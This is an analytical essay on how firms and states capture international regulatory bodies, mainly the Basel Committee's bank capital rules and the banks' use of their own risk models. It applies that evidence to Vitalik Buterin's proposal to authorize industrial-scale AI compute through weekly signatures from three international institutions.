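# Capture of international technical and regulatory bodies by powerful firms and states, and what it predicts for AI compute authorization

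## What capture is, how it is shown, and the proposal to authorize AI computing power

Compute authorization is a scheme in which large-scale AI hardware runs only while designated bodies keep approving it. "Compute" means processing power, in practice the many thousands of specialized chips on which companies train and run advanced AI models. A few international institutions would have the power to shut off the hardware behind one of the world's most valuable industries. Critics have long accused international institutions of serving the firms they regulate or their most powerful member states, which scholars call capture. Banking, food, shipping and telecommunications offer decades of evidence on how often capture happens and by what means.

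### Buterin's scheme

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a scheme of this kind in reply to his critics in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025; original title: "d/acc: one year later"). The "d/acc" program aims to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. People in the AI safety community had told him that this program was too slow because general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He therefore considered which regulation he would support in the worst case, with very high risk and perhaps five years to go.

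Buterin's first choice was legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. He would go further only if that proved too weak, with what he called "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware" (the original wording, as reproduced by Bitcoinist). The button would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks that a year of work on a wartime footing can achieve as much as a hundred ordinary years, and that a cut that large could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

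A modest version would require owners to register their hardware and prove where it is. In the more ambitious version, manufacturers would fit all industrial-scale AI hardware, but no consumer devices, with a trusted chip. The chip would let the hardware keep working only if it received a digital signature each week from each of three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any machine can check. The signatures would not identify particular devices, so the same three would unlock every machine in the world, and the institutions would have no practical way to approve one data center while shutting down another. If necessary, the scheme could also require zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything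 else, to be published on a blockchain, where anyone could see them.

Much of the design is meant to avoid the failures of ordinary regulation. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any safety law to exempt a government's own military and the companies close to it. A signature that works everywhere or nowhere leaves much less room for such exemptions than a legal order to shut down. He also distrusts rules tied to one measure of danger. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million. He thinks the weekly chore of collecting signatures would also help, by discouraging anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He prefers a limit that binds everyone equally to export controls, which depend on trusting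 only one's own side. He presents the scheme as a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

Related proposals differ on equal treatment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to computing resources. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses "offline licensing" of AI chips, which governments and developers might adopt if risks grew or when they deal with parties they trust less. If an authority can withhold licenses from parties it distrusts, whoever controls the licensing can use it against a rival.

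Buterin does not say which three institutions would sign, how each would reach its weekly decision, or who would appoint the people holding the keys. This omission is odd because the same essay warns that the center often becomes the source of risk. His example is the World Health Organization, which he says refused for years to accept that the COVID virus travels through the air. He remains suspicious of concentrated control. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacks the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race to build the most powerful systems before anyone else does. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he fears that a narrow coalition of corporate leaders, policymakers and national authorities would end up governing advanced AI. Part of his remedy is oversight across borders, which would depend on the quality of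 the bodies responsible for it.

The three-signature rule changes who benefits from deadlock. Many international bodies work by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member, or any member that matters, objects, and the industry can carry on as before. When AI hardware needs three signatures to keep running, deadlock shuts it down. A party that wants to prevent a pause therefore has to win over every institution that would otherwise refuse to sign, possibly all three, while a party that wants to cause one, such as a firm that has fallen behind or a state with few chips of its own, needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that a party has a one-in-five chance of winning over each institution and that the three chances are independent. Its chance of keeping the hardware running against the better judgment of all three would be 0.2³, or under 1 percent, and its chance of forcing a needless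 pause would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Independence is doubtful, however, because the same few strong states belong to most major international institutions, and pressure that works on one secretariat may well work on the next. If all three always gave way together, both chances would be one in five.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

The modern theory of capture begins with the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He acknowledged that some rules hurt the industries they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought these were exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory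 capture" does not appear in Stigler's article.

Stigler argued that the state offers industries its power to coerce, which an industry can use to get money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or encourage complements, or fixed prices. Butter producers, for example, want margarine suppressed. He expected powerful industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

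Device-blind signatures would make this kind of favor hard to grant, because a signature that unlocks every machine can't keep a newcomer out. But somebody still has to decide which hardware counts as industrial-scale, which factories may fit the trusted chip and how inspectors carry out their random checks, and those decisions affect firms differently. A pause that applies to everyone can also favor one company if it begins the week after that company finishes training a model and in the middle of its competitor's run.

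A small industry can win against a large public because it is easier to organize. ProMarket (2021), a publication on economics and regulation, traces this explanation to the economist Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organize to pay for lobbying, campaign contributions and jobs for retired politicians. Consumers are numerous, each loses little, and most never hear of the rule. Stigler added that voters cannot decide issues one at a time and must leave them to representatives with wide discretion.

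Stigler tested the theory on truck regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He reasoned that if economic interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where good roads could bear the load. Across 48 states, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the weight limit for four-wheel trucks, and the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to be strong evidence. These results are consistent with pressure from the railroads, but also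 partly with legislatures wanting to protect their roads. Stigler conceded that the link between good roads and heavy trucks could run in either direction.

The truck payload limits in Texas and Louisiana are more telling than the regression. Both states set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The number of stations doesn't affect how much damage a truck does to a road, but it does determine whether the truck competes with the railroad. The distinction makes sense only as a benefit to the railroad, which is about the strongest evidence of capture that the text of a rule can provide.

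Later writers have kept Stigler's main insight but made narrower claims. A retrospective in ProMarket, fifty years after his article, lists five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming, and cites his most famous line as an example. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a less absolute reading, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can do good on balance and still favor the large firms already in the market. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and an established company can bear the cost of that proof far more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also drove many small banks out of business. Regulation does not always favor large firms, though. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas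 equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because, as Stigler observed, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

### What has to be shown

A rule can serve the public and an incumbent at once, so showing that the incumbent gained does little to prove capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set three tests for anyone who alleges it. The first is to give a defensible account of the public interest, open to challenge, so that readers can see what the regulator should have done. The second is to show that policy moved away from that benchmark and toward the industry, and the third is to show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The Texas truck rule passes the first two tests easily. The evidence on the third is weaker than it looks, because Stigler infers the railroads'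 involvement from the content of the rule and produces no record of their lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced the value of a rule that still does more good than harm. An authority with the power to pause AI computing might still be worth having if pressure led it to keep signing authorizations for a few weeks too long, but it might be worse than none if one state could use it to switch off everyone else's hardware.

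Capture, on this approach, means that a firm, an industry or a state has caused a lasting shift in a body's decisions, away from the body's stated public purpose and toward its own interests. Influence is any effect a party has on a decision, and much of it is legitimate. For example, an engineer who tells a committee that its draft test will not work has influenced the committee, and the public may benefit.

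A strict standard that requires proof of intent will miss some cases of two kinds. In the first, called cognitive capture, regulators come to see a problem as the industry does, without bribes or threats, because they share its training, data or methods. This may leave no evidence that anyone planned it. In the second, officials drop a proposal because they expect a powerful member to object, before that member has said anything. Under a looser standard, however, any decision a company liked could count as capture. It is sounder to keep the strict standard for the word "capture" and to report the rest as influence whose extent is uncertain.

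International rule-making has its own weaknesses, which Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods explain in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) using two factors. The first is the forum: some bodies publish drafts, hear outsiders and answer to someone, while others meet privately in small groups. The second is the demand for rules in the public interest. This requires people who know they are being harmed (often only after a disaster), have organized allies with money and skill, and share an idea of what should replace the present rule. Where the forum is closed and few outsiders can follow the subject, the regulated industry faces little opposition. Open procedures alone do not solve this, because the right to comment on a 400-page technical draft is of little use to a group that cannot afford an engineer to read it. A weekly decision about the danger of unreleased AI models, based on evidence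 that companies guard as trade secrets, would be about as hard for outsiders to follow as any that an international body has made.

### Firms, states and the routes they use

Stigler wrote about industries inside one country. In an international body, a government may do the capturing, and the test needs adjusting because states are usually the members and the body exists to carry out what they agree. A state does nothing improper by arguing, bargaining and winning a vote. Capture begins when the body departs from its stated purpose for that state's benefit, for example by applying a gentler standard to strong members than to weak ones.

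A firm's influence is often hard to tell apart from its government's. A diplomat may read out a position drafted by a national champion, which is one of a country's largest firms in an industry, whose success the government treats as a national interest. The most informative cases are those where the firm and its government wanted different things, because the outcome is then some evidence of whose wishes counted.

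Firms and states can both influence a body through four channels. The first is seats and votes. A party can place its people in delegations (the groups that member states send to meetings), committees and secretariats, or gather the votes of members that depend on it. The second is expertise, since a party that supplies the data, the models and the first draft has settled much of the outcome before anyone votes. The third is the exit threat, a powerful member's warning that it will leave, ignore or punish the body if a decision goes against it. The fourth is implementation. A firm whose cooperation is needed to put a decision into effect (an implementer) can delay it, narrow it or carry it out in a way that suits the firm. Chip makers would be implementers under compute authorization.

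The first channel is the most visible and therefore the easiest to misread. Attendance is easy to count, but a company may send twenty people to a meeting to learn what is coming or to block a competitor's twenty, and a technical committee without anyone who has built the equipment would probably write bad rules. Evidence of influence has to connect the people to the text, for example by showing that a clause appeared after a company proposed it, that a limit was loosened between drafts without new data, or that a vote changed after a threat. Even a change that resulted from such influence may have improved the rules.

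A weak rule does not prove capture either. Dilution, the weakening, delay or dropping of a proposed rule between first draft and final text, can result from industry pressure. It can also result from a first draft with impossible requirements, from poor countries that could not afford to comply, or from a requirement for consensus, which pulls every text toward what the least willing member will accept. A strict rule may also be the result of capture, as the costs of drug approval suggest, if large firms sought the strictness to burden small ones. Telling these explanations apart depends mostly on the record of who asked for what, and when.

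Some of the bodies with such a record are treaty organizations or their offshoots, whose members are states, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the International Maritime Organization, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards. Others are groups of regulators and officials whose rules are not legally binding, such as the Basel Committee for banks and the Financial Action Task Force for money laundering. Others are company-led standards groups such as 3GPP, where most of the engineers who write the specifications for mobile networks work for the firms that will sell the equipment.

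## The Basel Committee: national regulators and their largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the world's standards for how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the Committee's first accord, of 1988, a bank needed capital worth 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. A corporate loan of $100 million counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while a government bond required none. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, points out that even a tiny cut in the requirement can save a large bank billions of pounds, which gives banks a strong reason to lobby over technical details.

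The Committee's members are central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Companies have no seats, so a bank that wants to change a rule has to persuade a regulator, usually its own. The Committee is therefore a good case for testing whether officials who are supposed to protect the world's financial stability act for their own country's largest banks.

### How a capital rule is made

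Since 2009 the Committee's agenda has generally come from the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, and from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the financial crisis. A working group of national experts drafts a proposal, and the Committee publishes it as a consultative document. Banks, trade associations, academics and the public have three months to reply. Sometimes the Committee also runs an impact study to estimate how much capital banks would need. At this stage regulators learn what a rule would cost their own banks and foreign ones. They then negotiate the final text, which needs unanimous support. According to *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022), the Committee has never taken a vote, so one determined member can hold up a proposal.

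The Committee's standards have no legal force, but its members promise in its charter to adopt them at home on schedule, and the Committee checks whether they do. More than 100 countries wrote Basel II, the second accord, into their law, though most had no say in drafting it.

Members also have selfish reasons to comply. A bank that operates abroad benefits when foreign supervisors regard its home rules as strong, and a country with strict rules wants its competitors to have them too. This desire for equally strict rules abroad was a major reason for the 1988 accord. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress pushed for higher capital at American banks, and the banks complained that their Japanese rivals held far less. According to Lall, American regulators then used the Committee to get a common minimum that would protect their banks' competitive position. Many other banks faced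 a stricter rule as a result.

### Leaked positions on thirty issues

Haselmann and colleagues studied 30 issues: 8 from Basel II (published in 2004) and 22 from Basel III (the rules that followed the 2008 crisis). The Committee keeps its negotiations secret, but the trade publication Risk.net reported which regulators objected to what, probably because someone in the working groups or on the staff leaked it. The researchers used those reports to code the positions of regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and for Basel III also the European Union. They filled gaps with parliamentary records, testimony and newspaper articles. For Basel II they also used earlier coding by Roman Goldbach, who published a study of unequal influence in global banking regulation in 2015.

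The researchers then scored the banks' replies to each consultation from −2, for a bank that wanted the proposal stopped, to +2, for strong support. They defined each country's national champion as its largest bank by assets. The researchers call their data "leaked voting records", which is misleading because the Committee does not vote. The data come mostly from press reports of regulators' positions, and the researchers assumed there was no opposition where they found no report of it.

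| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed the proposal | Regulator did not oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, more strongly than foreign champions | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed, about as strongly as foreign champions | 8 | 75 |
| Did not oppose | 0 | 53 |

No regulator opposed a proposal that its national champion had accepted. But in 83 of the 119 cases where the champion objected, the regulator did not, so these regulators were not simply doing what their banks wanted. Their response depended on how the proposal affected foreign champions. They opposed it in 78 percent of cases when it threatened their own champion more than foreign ones, and in about 10 percent when the champions had the same complaint.

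Haselmann and colleagues describe the overall effect as a 30 percent increase in the probability of opposition, but their regression gives percentage points. For each step down the scale in the champion's position, the probability that its regulator objected rose by about 30 points, adjusting for how often each country objects and how unpopular each issue was. The difference matters because regulators opposed only 21 percent of proposals on average, so a 30 percent increase would take that to 27 percent and a 30-point increase to 51 percent. The effect was 45 points on issues that divided the champions and a statistically insignificant 8 points on the others.

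Small banks had no measurable influence of their own. Their views seem to predict what the regulator did when considered alone, but those views often resembled the champion's, and their effect falls to about zero once the regression includes the champion's position.

A match between a bank's position and its regulator's doesn't show which came first, so the researchers also analyzed about 1,400 speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016. Software picked out the sentences about regulation and compared the number of positive and negative words in them. The probability that a speech favored regulation was about 6 percentage points lower in the six months after the Committee published a proposal that the champion opposed than in the six months before. On issues that divided the champions, the drop was 9 points. The tone on other economic subjects did not change. In slides for a later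 presentation, *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) report a barely significant drop of about 5 points across all issues and a statistically stronger drop of 9 to 10 points on the divided ones.

Haselmann and colleagues' best example is Germany's change of position on the output floor. The Committee was considering this rule, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models instead of the standard formula. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, head of bank supervision at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called such floors "a reasonable approach" because they kept complexity in check. In November 2016 he named "not introducing an output floor" as one of Germany's two main aims in the coming negotiations. Germany's national champion bank had strongly opposed the floor, and the researchers think the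 regulators changed sides to make the bank less likely to fall short of capital. The researchers have no record of what the bank and the Bundesbank said to each other.

Another example is less convincing. Andrew Bailey, a British regulator, first welcomed higher capital standards and later disagreed with people who thought banks still needed much more capital. He could have held both views all along. The 2022 paper attributes the later passage to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve, while the 2023 slides attribute it to Bailey. At least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to be careful with hand-coded data. The study also covers few countries, and the European Union's position is hardly independent of Germany's and France's. The study is still a working paper, and Sarkar's list of publications gives no journal for it.

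### Financial stability or private interest

A regulator might side with its largest bank because that bank's failure would wreck the national economy. Haselmann and colleagues tried to separate this motive from private interest with two comparisons. For one, they reasoned that regulators concerned with domestic stability would follow the champion less closely in countries where small banks hold more of the market. They found no such difference. On issues that divided the champions, the effect was 66 points in those countries and 45 points in the others.

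On divided issues, regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years shifted the tone of their speeches with the champion's position more than their colleagues did. The gap was larger when the cutoff was ten years.

I expect a very large bank to endanger a country's economy no matter how many small banks the country also has, so the first comparison is weak evidence against the stability motive.

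Haselmann and colleagues ran the second comparison only on speeches, not on the leaked positions, and it is not statistically significant across all issues. The pattern among former bankers could also reflect cognitive capture. The researchers favor private interest as the explanation but acknowledge that they cannot clearly rule out the alternatives.

The economist Takeo Hoshi suggests that a regulator and a bank in the same country may agree without capture. In *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (2023), he argues that nobody knows in advance exactly what a rule will do, so the two may study similar information and independently reach the same view. Koetter (2021), in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a discussion of an earlier draft, gives a hypothetical case in which higher capital ratios might ruin the business model of banks in continental Europe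 but hardly affect British and American ones, and regulators might learn this only from the consultation.

This explanation fits the main pattern quite well. Every bank dislikes a costly rule, so a regulator learns little from a complaint they all share, but may learn about a local problem when one country's bank complains. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that small banks had no effect, since they also know their local conditions.

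Committee members are supposed to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The leaked positions are good evidence that national interests, or at least the interests of the largest national banks, affected what members did. That shows influence, but it does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture.

### Unanimity and dilution

Haselmann and colleagues count 11 of the 30 proposals as diluted. The Committee delayed two, substantially relaxed two and dropped seven. One of the relaxed proposals was the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposure and ignores risk weights. The researchers report that the minimum fell from 5 percent in the proposal to 3 percent in the final rule. The 11 diluted proposals include all eight that divided the national champions, but only three of the other 22.

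The researchers blame the unanimity rule. American and British regulators resisted tougher rules for trading, a large business for their banks, while European regulators resisted higher capital requirements and limits on internal models. Each side could block a reform that the other could accept. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers can't test it directly because all 30 issues were decided under the same rule, and no Basel proposals were decided by majority for comparison.

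The study's coding also raises doubts. It counts capital floors, which Germany opposed, as dropped, but the final Basel III agreement contains an output floor. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026) describes this floor in the case of trading risks.

Hoshi also doubts that every change counts as watering down. A floor protects against errors and manipulation in banks' models, but relying on the standard formula can encourage banks to buy the riskiest assets within each category. Reasonable regulators can disagree about which danger is worse. He adds that unanimity may preserve useful differences between banking systems and make members more willing to carry out their agreements.

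Koetter's main objection is that the first draft already reflects discussions within and between countries that no outsider observed. If a powerful member made clear in those discussions that it would never accept some idea, the idea would not appear in the draft, and a count of diluted proposals would miss it. The figure of 11 may therefore understate the influence of banks and strong states, though it may also include some sensible corrections.

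The difference between shared and uneven costs is probably the most useful finding for compute authorization. A pause on every large AI data center would formally treat all owners alike, but most of the companies that would lose by it are based in a few countries. If those countries' regulators behaved like the Basel Committee's members, they would object while regulators elsewhere stayed quiet.

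### Access and influence in Basel II

Lall makes the strongest case that banks captured the Committee. When the Committee began to revise its 1988 accord, it aimed to at least maintain the overall level of capital and to keep promoting equal competition. These aims do not appear in the final text of 2004, which allowed banks to estimate their credit risk with their own models. In a 2006 impact study, the Committee forecast that capital requirements would fall by 7.1 to 26.7 percent for banks using the most advanced method and rise by 1.7 percent for those using the standard one. Generally, only large banks could afford the advanced method.

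This gives Lall a benchmark that the Committee had set for itself, which Haselmann and colleagues lack. The outcome departed from that benchmark in a way that favored large international banks. To explain how the banks achieved this, Lall adds timing to Mattli and Woods's account of closed forums and weak public demand. He argues that the order of events helps decide who wins. Early access is valuable, as Koetter explains, because a group that arrives after the first draft has to argue against choices that others have already made.

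Kevin Young studied the same negotiations through archives and interviews and reached a more cautious conclusion in *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012). Young found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to rule-makers, but that access did not always give them influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Lobbying can have this effect when banks want different things. For example, smaller German and French banks supported tighter treatment of internal models because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage.

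Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), covers lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries between 1998 and 2004. Young found several important cases of influence, but conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. Influence required a particular combination of conditions, which he describes as highly fragile.

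Lall and Young can both be right about Basel II, because large banks gained from the accord as a whole but lost some of the arguments over it. Young's evidence better shows who caused a particular change, and it makes the broad claim that banks controlled the process hard to accept.

### The crisis and the return of ordinary politics

The 2008 crisis created the kind of public demand Mattli and Woods describe, and heads of government took up a subject they had mostly left to specialists. In October 2009, Lall recognized the "tremendous political will" behind reform but predicted that Basel III would fail for the same reasons as Basel II.

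On capital, his prediction was too pessimistic. Even Bowman (2026), who wants to relax some of the rules, says in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* that the post-crisis reforms substantially increased bank capital. Public attention seems to have affected what regulators proposed more than what happened to proposals afterwards. In Haselmann and colleagues' data, three of the eight Basel II issues and eight of the 22 Basel III issues were diluted, almost the same share. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few issues and the study does not measure public attention.

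The pressure did not last. In 2015 and 2016 senior European regulators were already warning about the burden of new rules, and the Committee did not agree on the last part of Basel III until 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the meeting where American regulators proposed to relax their capital rules. One argument made there was that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that parts of the system might need recalibration.

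### Basel III in the United States

American regulators first proposed rules to carry out the 2017 agreement in July 2023. The proposal met what Debevoise (2026), a law firm, calls "significant backlash". Critics argued that a large increase in capital would make loans more expensive and put American banks at a disadvantage abroad, while supporters considered it crucial for financial stability, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The regulators never finalized the proposal.

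On March 19, 2026, they published a much milder version. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies involved, expected capital in the banking system to fall modestly and remain substantially higher than before the crisis. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had supported the 2023 proposals, voted against the new package. He counted more than 20 material ways in which it was weaker than Basel III. For example, it omits the output floor for trading risks and instead uses the standard formula as a ceiling. Barr calculated that the package, together with other recent and proposed changes, would reduce capital requirements for the largest banks by 6 percent, or $60 billion. He feared a "race to the bottom" if other countries followed.

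Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the departures modest. She argued that some were needed because American law, unlike the law in many other countries, does not let regulators rely on external credit ratings. She also pointed out that the largest departure makes the American rules stricter, since it stops banks from using internal models for credit risk. The package as a whole still lowers banks' requirements.

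The large banks wanted the change from 2023 to 2026, but that does not prove that their lobbying caused it. Bowman had also replaced Barr as head of supervision, and she has a different view of how much capital is enough. *Basel Endgame* (Cecchetti, Kress and Schoenholtz, 2025) argues that the United States could have avoided the choice between higher capital and international cooperation by adopting the Basel standards without changing total capital requirements.

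The American case weakens Hoshi's argument that unanimity makes members take implementation seriously. Davies (2025) observes that every member, including the American ones, backed a statement calling for Basel III to be implemented "in full and consistently" while the United States was visibly moving away from it. Bowman has since said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence" without regard to national differences, she would question whether the United States should take part.

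By December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) that the Fed planned to finish by the end of the year and that the industry expected few changes. The March version would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas the earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent.

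## Bank risk models and cigarette tests: relying on the industry's own measurements

From 1996 the Basel Committee let banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own statistical models of risk, so they could affect how much capital they held without an ally on the Committee. Cigarette makers had a similar advantage at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, where the industry's chemists developed the test for tar and nicotine. A regulator who accepts an industry's figures may be using the best ones available, or may no longer think to question them, which is called cognitive capture.

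### Persuasion without bribes

In the two decades before the 2008 crisis, American regulators gave banks much of what they wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubts that self-interest fully explains this, because many officials may have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He calls his explanation of how they came to believe it "cultural capture". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, called a similar tendency "cognitive capture".

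One mechanism is identity, since people trust those they regard as their own kind. In an experiment with Swiss officer trainees, participants trusted members of their own platoon more, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff of the new consumer protection bureau. When an executive mistook an official from the institution's regular regulator for a member of the bureau, the official said, "No, I'm one of you."

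Status works in a similar way. Researchers gave some players in a bargaining game a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the other players then offered them more money. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had Nobel Prize-winning economists arguing for efficient markets and financial innovation. The third mechanism is relationships. Regulators find it harder to act against people they meet regularly, and they mostly meet the industry. In early 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator said that his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 percent of them with large institutions or corporations.

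Regulators who have absorbed a group's worldview often can't identify where their beliefs came from, so neither money nor argument easily changes their minds, whereas a regulator who favors one side for money would accept a better offer from the other. Bribery laws don't address this influence over beliefs. Kwak concludes that it is less reliable for an industry than the traditional kind of influence but may last longer.

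Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. The experiments involved students and soldiers, and nobody can randomly assign friends to regulators and then see what rules they write. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes this problem, since any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes. There is some evidence that bank supervisors who identify with the financial sector perform their tasks less well, but it does not show that this identification led to any particular rule.

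### Value-at-risk

Kwak illustrates the influence of status with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability. If a bank's ten-day value-at-risk is $50 million at the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, and everyone knew they were wrong. Regulators who might not follow the mathematics of value-at-risk had to choose between those rules and a new theory that famous economists supported but that had little testing in practice.

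In January 1996 the Basel Committee amended its first accord to require capital against losses from movements in market prices. Banks could calculate the requirement with a standard method or, under supervision, with their own models if these met the qualitative and quantitative standards in Basel Committee (1996). American regulators went further in their final rule, the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), which required any bank with significant market risk to use its own value-at-risk model.

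Banks could comment on the plan before the Basel Committee adopted it, according to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). *The amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risk* (Hall, 1996) describes the changes that followed as major. For example, the Committee dropped a requirement to use two observation periods and gave banks more flexibility in weighting past data.

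This history fits Kwak's account but does little to prove it. A trading desk may hold thousands of positions that partly cancel out, and a simple table of charges will misstate the risk of many of them. A regulator with no wish to please banks could therefore have preferred the banks' own models. The changes after the consultation could have weakened the rules or sensibly corrected them.

### The Basel II credit formula

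Basel II applied the same idea to lending. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Banks that use the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose if that happened. Supervisors have to approve the models, and a fixed formula then turns the estimates into a capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out. For a one-year loan to a large company, which needs no maturity adjustment, it comes to:

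K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

K is the capital required, as a share of the loan. PD is the probability of default, and LGD ("loss given default") is the share of the loan the bank would lose after a default. R measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse.

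The formula starts from PD, the bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default in a normal year. G(PD) converts this into a threshold, the level to which the borrower's assets must fall before it defaults. The term with G(0.999) shifts the threshold to represent an economy so bad that a worse year should come only once in a thousand. N converts the result back into a probability, the borrower's chance of default in that bad year. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss. The last term subtracts the loss the bank expects in a normal year, which it should cover from income and provisions.

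The Committee also fixed R, which depends on PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R is close to 24 percent for the safest companies and falls toward 12 percent for the riskiest, which more often fail for company-specific reasons. Suppose a bank would lose 45 percent of a loan if the borrower defaulted, and it reports a default probability of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

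| Step | Reported probability 1% | Reported probability 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default probability in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, as a share of the loan | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Minus the loss expected in a normal year | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Capital required | 5.86% | 4.17% |

If a bank estimates a borrower's annual probability of default at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the capital requirement at the standard maturity of 2.5 years falls from 7.39 to 5.57 percent of the exposure, a cut of about 25 percent. A supervisor would have trouble showing that the lower estimate was wrong. With 200 such borrowers, the bank should expect two defaults a year at the higher probability and one at the lower, and the supervisor can't tell from a single year's count which is right.

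The Committee estimated R for companies from supervisors' data, and it chose the strict 99.9 percent level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. Basel II also included a scaling factor, intended to keep total capital roughly stable while still rewarding banks that adopted the advanced methods. But some of the industry's figures went into the formula itself. To set R for household loans, the Committee worked backwards from the amounts of capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves, and from supervisors' records of past losses, to values of R that would roughly reproduce them.

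### What German banks reported

Germany introduced Basel II gradually, which made it possible to test the banks' estimates. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied business loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. (Haselmann also worked on the study of regulators' leaked positions at Basel.) Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others whose requirement did not. The bank had to estimate default probabilities for both.

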